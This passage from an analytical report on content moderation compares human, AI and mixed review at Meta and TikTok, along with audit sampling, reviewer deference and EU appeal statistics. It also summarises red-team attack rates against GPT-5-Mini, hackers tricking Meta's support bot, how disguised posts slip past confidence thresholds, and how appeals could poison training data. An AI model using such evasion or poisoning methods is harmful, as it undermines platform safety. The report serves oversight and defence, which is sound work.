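| GPT-5-Mini, paid attackers | 1.5% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5-Mini with improved robustness, paid attackers | 0.4% | 11.7% |
| Dreadnode's challenges, all users | 2.0% | 48.8% |

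Every system looks fairly safe in the first column, but two look easy to break in the second. Both columns are correct. The attackers in *IH-Challenge* were competing for a bounty, usually $510, and averaged 33 attempts per task against the original GPT-5-Mini and 52 against the more robust version, while a casual attacker might give up after three.

Neither column shows how many people use the weakness on a real platform, although the Roblox players show that persistence is realistic. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that after finding a harmful response, a red team may not know how likely the same prompt is to produce it again. The team can find out by repeating the prompt, but that won't show how many users would think of the prompt themselves.

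How often members use a disguise affects which weakness a team should repair first. Suppose the forum's red team finds two ways to disguise spoilers. One gets past the moderator nine times in ten, but members use it only ten times a month, so about nine spoilers get through. The other works one time in ten and members try it 2,000 times a month, so about 200 get through. Ranking by the red team's success rates would put the first disguise on top, even though the second lets through more spoilers. To find out how often members use each one, the forum has to search its recent posts, including those it approved, and have people read a random sample of the matches.

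## Comparing human, AI and mixed review

Reading random samples of posts requires people, and the biggest platforms are employing fewer of them to review content. Meta and TikTok both argue that AI does much of this work faster and more accurately. They may well be right about the average post, but there is much less evidence that this holds for posts that someone has disguised.

### Meta's move to AI review

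In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside firms to enforce its rules. Those firms include Accenture, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta wants AI to handle repetitive reviews of graphic material and to police areas such as drug sales and scams, where people keep changing their tactics. Its staff will still write the policies, evaluate the systems and make the decisions it considers riskiest, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

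The company gave several early test results, with little detail about how it got them.

| Task | Result that Meta reported | What Meta left out |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the theft of login details | Caught 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught | How many honest messages the system blocked |
| Finding sexual solicitation | Caught twice as much as review teams, with a rate of mistakes more than 60% lower | The size and languages of the sample |
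| Finding fake celebrity accounts | User reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80% | Whether impersonators moved on to less famous people |
| Finding scam adverts | Views of adverts with scams and other serious violations fell by 7% | How long the fall lasted |

The scam result is the most relevant to evasion because people had already missed those attempts. In another case, the AI stopped an account takeover after detecting a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. Each event looked harmless alone, so part of the AI's advantage may come from having access to more of the account's activity than a frontline reviewer does. A person with the same information might have noticed the pattern too, but nobody could employ enough people to watch every login.

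By June, language models at Meta had taken over about half of the review requests that used to go to people, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta planned to raise this share to about 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) presents the 90% figure as a cut in staff, but it refers to review tasks. The summaries also differ on timing, since The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the first half of the change to 2025.

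The Financial Times reported that the change should save billions of dollars a year. Meta denied that cost was the reason and pointed to quality, saying that on average the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. Employees told the newspaper that the models were still removing or hiding harmless posts, and that Meta was moving too fast without good enough measures of performance.

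Employees were blunter when they spoke to the Guardian in November. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that they described "skeleton teams" and systems that struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English. One had tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Another said it had become much harder to reach anyone who could fix a mistake, even for people who knew someone at the company.

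The size of the cuts is uncertain because two summaries of the same Guardian story differ. Harrison Dupré writes that some teams kept half or two-thirds of their staff, while bdnews24.com reports in *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) that they lost half or two-thirds. In both accounts, some teams lost about half their people.

The Guardian also cited Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship. The group recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in all of 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about six times as many per month. This fits the employees' account but isn't strong evidence for it. The group counts the cases it hears about, and may hear about more as it becomes better known. Some of the takedowns may also have been correct, and human reviewers may have made some of them.

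### What the 13% leaves out

Meta's figures and its employees' complaints can both be true. The invented test below has 10,000 cases, most of them in English.

| | Cases | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9,000 | 900 | 720 |
| Other languages | 1,000 | 100 | 150 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 870 |

The AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more in other languages. An employee who works on Amharic or Tagalog would see the system getting worse while the company accurately reported an improvement. Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. The first figure is a share of people and the second is a number of languages, so comparing them doesn't show how much coverage grew. Neither figure measures the AI's accuracy in each language.

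An average can hide differences in severity in the same way. Few people would call it an improvement if an AI corrected ten wrongly removed jokes but missed one threat against a child, even though the total number of mistakes would fall.

The 10% is hard to interpret without knowing how many violations people found. Suppose a test contains 1,000 violations. If people caught 800, the AI caught 880 and cut the misses from 200 to 120. If people caught only 400, the AI caught 440 and still missed 560.

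It also matters who decides what counts as a mistake. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before letting it make real ones. This is a sensible check on ordinary posts, but if the reviewers' decisions are treated as correct, the test can measure evasion only as far as those reviewers recognise it. If neither they nor the AI know what "the picnic" means on the film forum, approving the post will count as correct. If the AI has worked out the meaning and the reviewers haven't, its correct decision will count as a mistake.

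It is also uncertain which model the figures describe. The Financial Times reported that Meta had been using Google's Gemini and had recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. In November, Meta gave the Guardian the same 13% and 10% as the result of its "latest tests". The two models may perform identically, but a company that changes its moderation model should publish separate results for each.

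Meta would learn little about how people respond to the new moderator from a comparison on past cases, however well designed. In EvoHarmBench's staged attacks, the average evasion rate doubled once the attacker could revise its posts. Meta would need to repeat its comparison on posts written after the AI took over.

### What Meta's public numbers add

Meta also publishes the precision of removals for its moderation as a whole. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, it was about 91% on Facebook and about 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

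These figures don't suggest that Meta's moderation got worse everywhere. They do mean that about one removal in 11 on Facebook is a mistake, and a decline in smaller languages could easily go unnoticed in a global average.

A company can also raise its precision by removing less. In early 2025 Meta began requiring more confidence before removing posts and switched off some automated systems that made too many mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) credits these steps, among others, with halving enforcement mistakes in the United States. Bullying and violent content on Facebook rose slightly over the same period, although Meta attributes this partly to more people sharing such content.

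Missed violations should show up in prevalence, Meta's estimate of how much of what people see breaks its rules. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta says language models closed gaps in its enforcement. The drop is probably the best public sign that the new systems find violations the old ones missed.

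However, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) had announced in March that AI would start helping to measure prevalence and that the next reports would reflect this, so the measuring method may have changed between the two figures. On Instagram, a change in how Meta trained the reviewers who label the samples had recently made the same measure appear to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. That rise is about as big as the fall that Meta credits to its language models.

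Using AI to measure prevalence has a more basic problem. A disguise that gets past the moderation model may also get past the measurement model, and both would then label the post harmless. People should label at least part of the sample without seeing the AI's decisions.

### TikTok's cuts

In August 2025, TikTok announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London, putting more than 400 jobs there at risk. In an open letter, the TUC's *Unions and online safety campaigners call on MPs to stop TikTok*, British unions and campaigners objected that the company was replacing skilled staff with unproven AI and with badly paid workers in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines. They also accused TikTok of union-busting because it announced the cuts eight days before a vote on union recognition.

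TikTok rejected the accusation and said the changes were meant only to make moderation faster and more effective. Quinn reports in *Campaigners Demand TikTok "Comes Clean" Over AI Job Cuts* that the company also said about a third of the affected jobs were in a team that does work such as labelling data. This is only partly reassuring, because a company needs labels to train an AI moderator and to check whether it works.

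When a parliamentary committee asked TikTok for evidence, the company replied in November 2025 that its own analysis showed a positive effect on safety, but it provided neither the data nor a risk assessment, as Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025) reports. In *TikTok boss defends AI use*, Ali Law, a TikTok policy director, told Jacobs that newer models can distinguish a knife in a cooking video from a knife in a fight, and that the company introduces them gradually so people can step in if results disappoint.

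TikTok prefers to cite figures on what it removes. In late 2025 it said that automation carried out about 86% of its removals. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) puts the share at more than 97% of the over 188 million videos removed in the second quarter of 2026. TikTok also says that it takes down over 99% of the violating videos it removes before anyone reports them.

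None of these percentages measures accuracy. Suppose users upload 1,000 videos that break the rules. TikTok removes 500, 495 of them before anyone reports them, and never notices the other 500. It could truthfully say that 99% of its removals were proactive, because that rate leaves out the videos it missed, including any disguised so well that nobody reported them.

Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that human moderators protect the public from what gets past the software. Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* describes the opposite mistake, in which the platform penalised the British fact-checking charity's own educational content. The charity suspects that the system reacted to keywords or themes without taking the content's purpose into account.

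Some of the dismissed moderators have taken TikTok to an employment tribunal, according to Briefly's *TikTok sued by former workers over alleged union-busting*. They had wanted more say in how they kept the platform safe. The moderators have an interest in arguing that their work was necessary, and TikTok in arguing that it wasn't, so the missing data matters.

### What a fair comparison needs

Research outside the companies doesn't necessarily settle whether people or models are more accurate. When Kaushik and colleagues tested models on Roblox chat, they treated two human annotators' labels as the correct answers. That was a good way to find the models' errors, but it couldn't show the annotators' own. People in ordinary review jobs are far from perfect, as Blackwell's participants made clear.

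To compare AI and human review fairly, a company would give the same random sample of posts to the AI and to reviewers working at their normal speed. A separate panel that knows the language would then decide the correct answers and record any disagreements among its members. The panel would have access to the accounts and more time than the reviewers, but would not see either verdict. The company would report results separately by language, severity and type of disguise.

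The comparison should also include mixed review, in which the AI decides most cases and people decide the rest. The figures below are invented. They assume that a human review costs 50 cents, an AI review costs one cent, and 9,000 of 10,000 posts are easy enough for the AI to classify with high confidence.

| | Mistakes on 9,000 posts where the AI is sure | Mistakes on 1,000 posts where it is unsure | Total mistakes | Cost |
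|---|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | 380 | 120 | 500 | $5,000 |
| AI decides everything | 180 | 255 | 435 | $100 |
| AI decides when sure, people decide the rest | 180 | 120 | 300 | $600 |

The AI outperforms human reviewers by 13% here, but replacing them completely would be a mistake. Mixed review is the best of the three options, and a company that compares only human and AI review would miss it. Mixed review costs $500 more than AI alone and avoids 135 more errors, at less than $4 per error.

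The result depends on people judging posts better than the AI where its confidence is low. If people also find those posts hard, mixed review could cost more and gain nothing. Companies can check this cheaply by having both people and the AI judge a sample of them.

### Why confidence fails against evasion

In escalation by confidence, a platform might remove posts when the AI's estimated probability of a violation is above 0.95, approve them when it is below 0.05, and send the rest to a person. Meta already does something similar. It said in 2025 that language models were taking posts out of its review queues when they were "highly confident" that the posts broke no rule, so that reviewers could focus on likelier violations.

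Sending posts with middling scores to a person works well if those are the posts the AI tends to get wrong. For honest posts, they often will be. A mangled sentence or a quoted slur may well get a middling score, and a person then reviews it.

Evaders try to get a low score. A spoiler that mentions only "the picnic" might get 0.01 from a model that wasn't trained on that code word, the same score as a post about sandwiches. The better the disguise, the less likely a person is to check the post. If no one does, the company gets no new example to learn from, so the same disguise may keep working for months.

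Changing the thresholds doesn't help much. If the platform automatically approved only posts scoring below 0.02, its reviewers might receive tens of thousands of extra posts a day, nearly all of them harmless, and the picnic post at 0.01 would still get through. Hu and colleagues' attacks on the classifier Jev also showed that a determined attacker can find wording that a moderator misjudges with high confidence.

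Letting AI clear reported posts carries an extra risk because some of them do break the rules, like the Polish curtain post that users kept reporting. A platform that does this should still have people review a share of those posts, however high the AI's confidence score is.

### How many approvals to check

The remedy is an audit in which people read posts drawn at random from everything the AI approved, regardless of the AI's confidence.

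Suppose one approved post in 1,000 is an evasion. An audit of 3,000 random approved posts has about a 95% chance of including at least one evasion, because the chance of including none is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. At a minute a post, the audit takes 50 hours of work. The sample doesn't have to grow with the platform, because the calculation is practically the same for a million approvals as for a billion.

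It does have to grow as evasions become rarer.

| Share of approved posts that are evasions | Chance that 3,000 posts include at least one | Posts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Almost 100% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 95% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 26% | About 30,000 |

These figures assume that the auditor recognises an evasion on sight, which is optimistic because evasions are designed to look innocent. If auditors recognise only half, the chance of finding one at the 0.1% rate drops from 95% to 78%, and they need to review about 6,000 posts to get back to 95%. Auditors should therefore see the thread and the account as well as the post. Some of them should also know the community, because a regular on the film forum will spot "the picnic" immediately.

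Finding one evasion is also much easier than measuring how many there are. If a team audits 3,000 approved posts and finds three evasions, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.02% to 0.29%. On a service with a million approvals a day, that is between 200 and 2,900 evasions a day. To have an 80% chance of noticing that the rate had doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, the team would need to read about 23,500 posts from before the change and as many from after. Few teams will do this every week. A small audit is mainly useful for finding a disguise nobody knew about, which the team can then search for across the platform.

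A team can find more evasions by sampling more heavily where evasion is more likely. Suppose 50,000 of the million approved posts come from accounts with earlier violations, and these posts contain half of the 1,000 evasions. A random sample of 3,000 approved posts will include about three evasions on average. A sample of 1,500 posts from the accounts with earlier violations and 1,500 from everyone else will include about 16.

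To estimate the overall evasion rate, the team then has to correct for sampling suspect accounts more heavily. Each evasion found among those accounts represents about 33 posts, while each one found elsewhere represents about 633. The team also has to keep sampling the other accounts, even though they yield less than one evasion on average, because the audit can't otherwise catch someone with a clean record.

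### What else should send a post to a person

Platforms can use other signals alongside confidence, and each has a weak point that an evader can exploit.

| Reason for human review | Where it helps | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Possible severity | Rare but serious harms, such as a threat | A coded offer of drugs looks trivial, so it gets a low severity score |
| Account history | People who keep trying after a block | New and stolen accounts have no violations, and honest users carry the record of past mistakes |
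| User reports | Disguises that some readers understand and object to | Nobody reports in a closed group that likes the content, and people can organise false reports |
| Disagreement between models | Posts that one model understands and another doesn't | Both models may miss the same disguise |

Severity can mean how harmful a post is or how serious the consequences of a moderation decision are. Meta's promise to keep human reviewers for high-impact decisions is mostly about the consequences, since its examples are disabled accounts and reports to the police. This protects people whom the AI wrongly accuses. It does nothing about a disguised post that the AI approves, because an approval doesn't look like a high-impact decision, even if the post advertises fentanyl to teenagers.

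Account history is a useful signal, but evaders can exploit it by buying or stealing accounts with good records. In 2026, hackers tricked Meta's AI support bot into giving them access to other people's Instagram accounts, affecting about 20,000 accounts, according to Hutchinson. A sudden change in an account's behavior is therefore also worth checking, and Meta's own example of an account takeover suggests that AI is good at noticing such changes.

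Disagreement between models can reveal uncertainty that a single confident score hides. Comparing models works best when they have different information, for instance if one gets only the post and the other also gets the replies. Two similar models trained on the same decisions will mostly agree, including when they are wrong.

CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, argues that platforms enforce their rules inconsistently against accounts with large followings that repeatedly spread hateful content. A platform could send more of these accounts' borderline posts to human reviewers, since wrongly removing a post or wrongly leaving it up affects a larger audience. CyberWell also points out that abuse can appear in comments, usernames and audio, which a system built around posts may not examine together.

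With limited staff, the safest plan is probably to divide reviewers' time in advance. A team that can read 1,000 posts a day might review 700 that the AI is unsure about, 200 flagged by reports and the other signals, and 100 randomly chosen approvals. The random checks would total 3,000 in a month. Without a fixed share, managers will be tempted to cut these checks on every busy day, because they are the only ones for which nobody is waiting for an answer.

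### Whether reviewers correct the AI or follow it

Mixed review helps only if people change the AI's wrong decisions, and there are good reasons to worry that they won't. Reviewers with speed targets can finish a case faster by agreeing with the AI. The Google survey of abuse detection warned that fluent explanations make human moderators more likely to accept wrong ones. Meta says that people oversee its systems, but its announcements give no figure for how often those people overrule the systems.

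Following the AI can also stop a tired reviewer from making a mistake. In the invented table, the AI gets 200 of 1,000 escalated posts wrong.

| | AI alone | Reviewer who doesn't see the AI's verdict | Reviewer who sees it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI mistakes left uncorrected, of 200 | 200 | 50 | 120 |
| New mistakes, in the 800 posts the AI got right | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Total mistakes | 200 | 130 | 140 |
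| Decisions that match the AI's | 100% | 77% | 90% |

The reviewer who sees the AI's verdict lets through more than twice as many of the AI's own mistakes as the one who doesn't, even though the totals in the last two columns are nearly equal. Showing the verdict is therefore worse against evasion, because evaders look for the AI's mistakes and repeat them, while a reviewer's own mistakes are scattered.

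A high rate of agreement between reviewers and the AI is poor evidence that the AI is accurate. In the last row, agreement rises from 77% to 90% simply because reviewers saw the AI's answer first. Agreement is even weaker evidence if the AI learned from the reviewers. Meta trained its models partly on people's past decisions in appeals, according to heise online, so the models and the reviewers may make the same mistakes.

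A platform can easily measure how much reviewers defer to the AI by hiding its verdict in a random half of cases and comparing their mistakes with those in the other half. It can also include some cases with known answers and deliberately wrong AI advice. If reviewers rarely object, the platform should have them record their own decision before they see the AI's. That takes longer, so it makes most sense for serious cases and for the audit sample.

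### The Oversight Board's questions

The Oversight Board responded to Meta's plans within days. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, saw large potential benefits, including fewer wrongful removals, better explanations and less disturbing work for people. But they warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They asked for regular audits of how the systems perform in practice, and urged Meta to publish the results of its testing and red-teaming across different cultures and conflict zones.

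On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board opened a wider inquiry, which it describes in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). It plans to write guidance for the whole industry and has asked the public for comments. Its questions include how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, which content should go to people and by what route, and how outsiders could test and audit the systems. It also wants research on languages with little training data and on images, video and sound.

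Comments alone aren't enough to answer the first of these, since most commenters lack the data. CyberWell, for instance, submitted examples of coded antisemitism and of posts that use humour or disclaimers as cover. These make good test cases, but they can't show how often Meta's AI misses such content.

The Oversight Board is better placed than most to request more detailed data, because Meta gave it early, confidential access to the new system's deployment. It could ask for the 13% and 10% figures broken down by language and severity, the results of a human audit of posts the AI confidently approved, and the rates at which reviewers overrule the AI with and without seeing its decision. The Board could publish those rates without revealing any code words.

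## What appeal records show

Meta doesn't publish how often its reviewers overrule its AI, but EU law requires it and other large platforms to publish how often they reverse their own decisions after a user complains. In the second half of 2025, very large platforms reversed 39% of the decisions that EU users contested. This doesn't mean that platforms get 39% of all their decisions wrong, and the figure provides very little evidence about people who evade moderation successfully.

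### From notice to correction

Suppose the film forum's moderator has learned that "the picnic" can mean the hero's death, and removes a member's post about a real picnic. The member can't appeal unless the forum notifies her. The notice should explain how the forum read the phrase, not just say "You broke our rules", so that she can reply that she was describing lunch. Someone then reviews the post again, with her reply. If that person also gets it wrong, she may be able to appeal to a body outside the forum. If she wins, the forum should look for other posts it removed for the same reason, since most of the people who wrote them probably didn't appeal.

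Someone had added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to Meta's list of banned images, so software removed the copies that people posted. The Verge reported in 2022 that 215 people appealed and 98% of the appeals succeeded, yet Meta kept the cartoon on the list until the Oversight Board took up the case. Ten successful appeals about one image should have been enough to make someone check the list.

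The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) makes most of these steps legal duties. Under Article 17, a service that hosts users' content must give reasons when it removes or demotes a post, stops payments or suspends an account. It must state the facts and rule it relied on, any use of automation and the ways to contest the decision. It doesn't have to give reasons to people who send deceptive commercial content in bulk, so spammers don't learn from the notice what went wrong.

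Article 20 of the Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them by automated means alone. The Act doesn't specify how much a person has to do, so a reviewer who accepts an AI's suggestion after three seconds might satisfy the wording without checking anything. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) includes a question to the European Commission about how it enforces this rule.

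Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reports that there are now eleven, all free for users. Platforms must cooperate in good faith but don't have to accept the result.

These legal duties don't guarantee a working appeal. The Commission has preliminarily found that Meta failed to give users a compliant way to challenge its decisions, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

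### Forty-five million complaints

*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the platforms' own reports. Of the 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome, 17.7 million (39%) led platforms to reverse their decisions fully or partly. Google Search reported another 17.8 million complaints without outcomes. Reversal rates vary widely between services.

| Service | Complaints, July to December 2025 | Decisions reversed |
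|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

A reversal may not mean that the first decision was wrong, though the compilation calls the reversal rate the closest thing in the data to a "self-graded error rate". It would be strange if SHEIN, an online fashion retailer, were wrong about nearly everything it took down. A seller may be able to get a listing restored by sending a missing document, in which case the first decision was reasonable at the time. The services also define complaints differently.

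The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports an older, lower reversal rate of 30%, based on 165 million appeals since the Act took effect. The difference between 30% and 39% could mean that moderation got worse or that different people appealed.

### Why the reversal rate isn't the error rate

Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly, for an error rate of 10%. Users appeal 200 of the wrongful removals and 300 of the correct ones. If the second review is perfect, the platform reverses 200 of the 500 appealed decisions, or 40%.

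The reversal rate depends on who appeals. In the next table, the platform makes the same 1,000 mistakes every time.

| | Wrong removals appealed | Correct removals appealed | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 200 | 300 | 40% |
| A one-click form encourages people to try their luck | 200 | 1,800 | 10% |
| Warnings about unfounded appeals put people off | 150 | 50 | 75% |

The last platform looks the worst and the second looks the best, although they are equally accurate. The warnings also deter 50 people with good cases from appealing, a harm the rate does not show.

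Second reviewers also make mistakes. The Hyderabad newspaper lost its appeal because the second reviewer repeated the first one's mistake. If reviewers in the original example corrected only half of the 200 wrong removals, the reversal rate would fall to 20% and the platform would seem to have improved.

YouTube's 9.6% could therefore mean that it makes few mistakes, that it gets many hopeless appeals, or that it is reluctant to reverse its decisions. Some evidence points to hopeless appeals. In the same half-year, YouTube issued 1.52 million of the roughly 1.65 million suspensions across platforms for "manifestly unfounded" complaints. But YouTube itself decides which complaints are unfounded, so an overly strict reviewer would produce the same pattern.

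Global Dating Insights reports that later checks confirmed 97.6% of TikTok's automated decisions, while users who appealed won 46% of the time. Both figures can be right. Suppose TikTok's software removes a million posts, 24,000 of them wrongly. If users appeal 12,000 of the wrongful removals and 14,000 of the correct ones, TikTok will reverse 46% of the appealed decisions. This example shows that the figures are compatible, but not that they are accurate.

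Meta uses a much larger denominator for its mistakes: it said that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter of 2025. According to Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*, that was at least 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or roughly one removal in ten.

Reversals give a minimum error rate for removals. In the original example, 200 reversals out of 10,000 removals mean that at least 2% of the removals were wrong, provided the second reviews were right. The true rate is 10%, because another 800 people whose posts were wrongly removed never appealed.

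### Cases the platform did not defend

Outside bodies seem to rule against platforms even more often. Platforms reported that these bodies decided 7,770 disputes in the second half of 2025 and ruled against the platform in 85.5% of them. Platforms may have lost many of these cases because they never sent the evidence.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) separates default decisions from decisions made after reviewing the content. The centre, one of the certified bodies, first checks that a dispute is within its scope and then asks the platform for the content. If the platform doesn't provide it within 30 days, the centre can decide for the user by default. Between April 2025 and March 2026, it issued 7,378 default decisions. It reviewed the content in 2,907 cases, overturning the platform's decision in 1,714 and upholding it in 1,193.

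User Rights, a similar body in Berlin, has the same problem. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report that when User Rights ruled on restricted content it had expected to see, it based 66% of its decisions on the platform's failure to send information.

| Body | Share of all decisions against the platform | Share after a review of the substance |
|---|---|---|
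| Appeals Centre Europe | 88% | 59% |
| User Rights | 84% | 72% |

Two of the five people who wrote that article work for User Rights, and the other three work for a company that sells moderation software. They have reason to present outside review as valuable, but they are open about the missing information. User Rights' 84% also includes cases where the platform gave in early, and giving in early is different from ignoring the request.

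Default decisions matter most for suspended accounts. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts but obtained the content for fewer than 150 of them.

| What the user wanted | Cases where the centre saw the content | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Removed content restored | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Reported content taken down | More than 2,100 | 63% |
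| A suspended account restored | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Suspensions are the only group where the centre mostly agreed with the platform after seeing the evidence, but counting defaults as wins for the people appealing would make them look like the platforms' worst area. The reviewed cases may not be typical, since platforms might find it easier to send evidence when they have a strong case.

Users filed about one outside dispute for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. People who persist that far probably have stronger cases than average, or at least more time to pursue them, so even the 59% is not an error rate.

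Users may also win an appeal and still get nothing. At User Rights, people got the outcome they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok but in fewer than 7% against Meta's platforms. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to decide, and often never learned whether the platform had complied. A default decision helps even less when the user's account is gone, because nobody has examined the reason for the ban.

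### Violations that stay up

Someone who gets a disguised drug advert past the moderator has nothing to appeal. Suppose that in the original example, a new disguise lets through 1,000 violations that the platform would have removed before. The platform now removes 9,000 posts, still including 1,000 removed by mistake. If appeal rates stay the same, about 267 people whose posts were correctly removed appeal instead of 300, so the reversal rate rises from 40% to 43%. A team watching that rate might conclude that its moderator had become too strict and make it more lenient.

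People who report violations can appeal, but on many services they rarely do. *Appeals by Reporters*, from Tumblr's owner Automattic, covers 153 such appeals to the company. Automattic classified 144 as invalid because they didn't contest a decision on an earlier report. It rejected eight and approved one.

Organised groups are the exception. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed more than 1,000 cases about reported content from campaigners against hate speech, and overturned the platform's decision in 68% of them. For digiQ, a Slovak group, the figure was 84%. Its cases mostly concerned hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or the platform had never assessed. Scam reports are growing too. According to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026), the centre found violations in 86% of more than 1,000 cases in which platforms had left reported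 scams online.

These cases point to specific misses, so a team could use them to check whether its moderator understands Slovak insults. The team can't use them to measure how much abuse gets through, because the groups choose what to report and probably leave out doubtful posts. The cases also include only violations that someone outside the evader's circle recognised. Finding the rest still requires an audit of random approvals.

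### Banned chatbot accounts

Chatbot users usually can't appeal a refusal, though they can reword the request or give up. Formal appeals mostly concern bans. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives figures for the company's products, including the chatbot Claude. Readers can compare these with the figures Anthropic published for the previous half-year.

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
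|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Overturned, as a share of appeals | 3% | 11% |
| Overturned, as a share of bans | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Bans rose almost eightfold and the reversal rate more than tripled, but the share of bans that were appealed barely changed, at about 3.5%. The higher reversal rate may mean that Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned more people, or that it became more willing to admit them.

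The 0.4% is a minimum, and it could be far below the true error rate for ordinary customers. Someone who opened 500 accounts to commit fraud is unlikely to appeal 500 bans. If people like that owned 80% of the banned accounts and never won an appeal, the overturned bans would come to about 1.8% of the rest. The published figures also don't separate bans for dangerous requests from other bans. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported country as one of the grounds for a ban, and we can't learn from mistakes of that kind how well the safeguards understand language.

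In August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and Roblox and Reddit as very large platforms, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). But Articles 20 and 21 of the act apply to online platforms, so the search engine designation doesn't by itself give a banned ChatGPT user the right to an outside review.

### The Oversight Board as a court of last resort

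People who lose an appeal to Meta can turn to the Oversight Board, which Meta funds. The board gives priority to cases that have wide impact, matter to public debate, or raise important questions about Meta's policies. In standard decisions, the board examines a case in depth and makes recommendations, while expedited decisions are for emergencies. Both types are binding on Meta, as are summary decisions.

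The Oversight Board's recommendations are not binding on Meta. By the end of 2025, Meta had responded to 326 of them and committed to implementing, or exploring whether it could implement, 80%. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), which is Meta's own account, credits the Board with making some notices to users more specific.

The Oversight Board long reviewed only content but has now started reviewing account bans. In June 2026 it said that one ban raised "serious questions" about due process, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). Cases don't always start with a user's appeal. The Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) announces a case that Meta itself referred, although the account's owner never appealed. The account was banned for its name and profile picture.

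Appeals Centre Europe, one of the EU's dispute bodies, decides thousands of disputes, but platforms can ignore its decisions, which don't include general comments on policy. The Board decides few cases but can ask Meta to rewrite a rule. That helps when a new disguise exploits a gap in the policy, because correcting individual decisions won't close the gap.

### Learning from appeals without being taught by evaders

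Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms use outside decisions to find rules they apply inconsistently, adjust the thresholds of automated systems and retrain reviewers. That makes sense for finding problems. Using successful appeals directly as training examples is riskier, even though someone has checked the first decision and found it wrong.

In the original example, training a model on the 500 appealed posts would leave out the 800 wrong removals that nobody contested and the violations the platform had approved. The model would also learn most about the kinds of people who appeal, so if online sellers contest every removal and sex educators give up, it will become fairer to sellers.

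Evaders could also use appeals to corrupt the training data. Suppose a group posts 100 spoilers about "the picnic" and appeals every removal, claiming the posts are about lunch. If a hurried reviewer accepts 20 of the appeals, the moderator gets 20 examples that teach it to ignore the code. Someone who knows the forum should check reversals before they are used for training, especially when many concern the same phrase.

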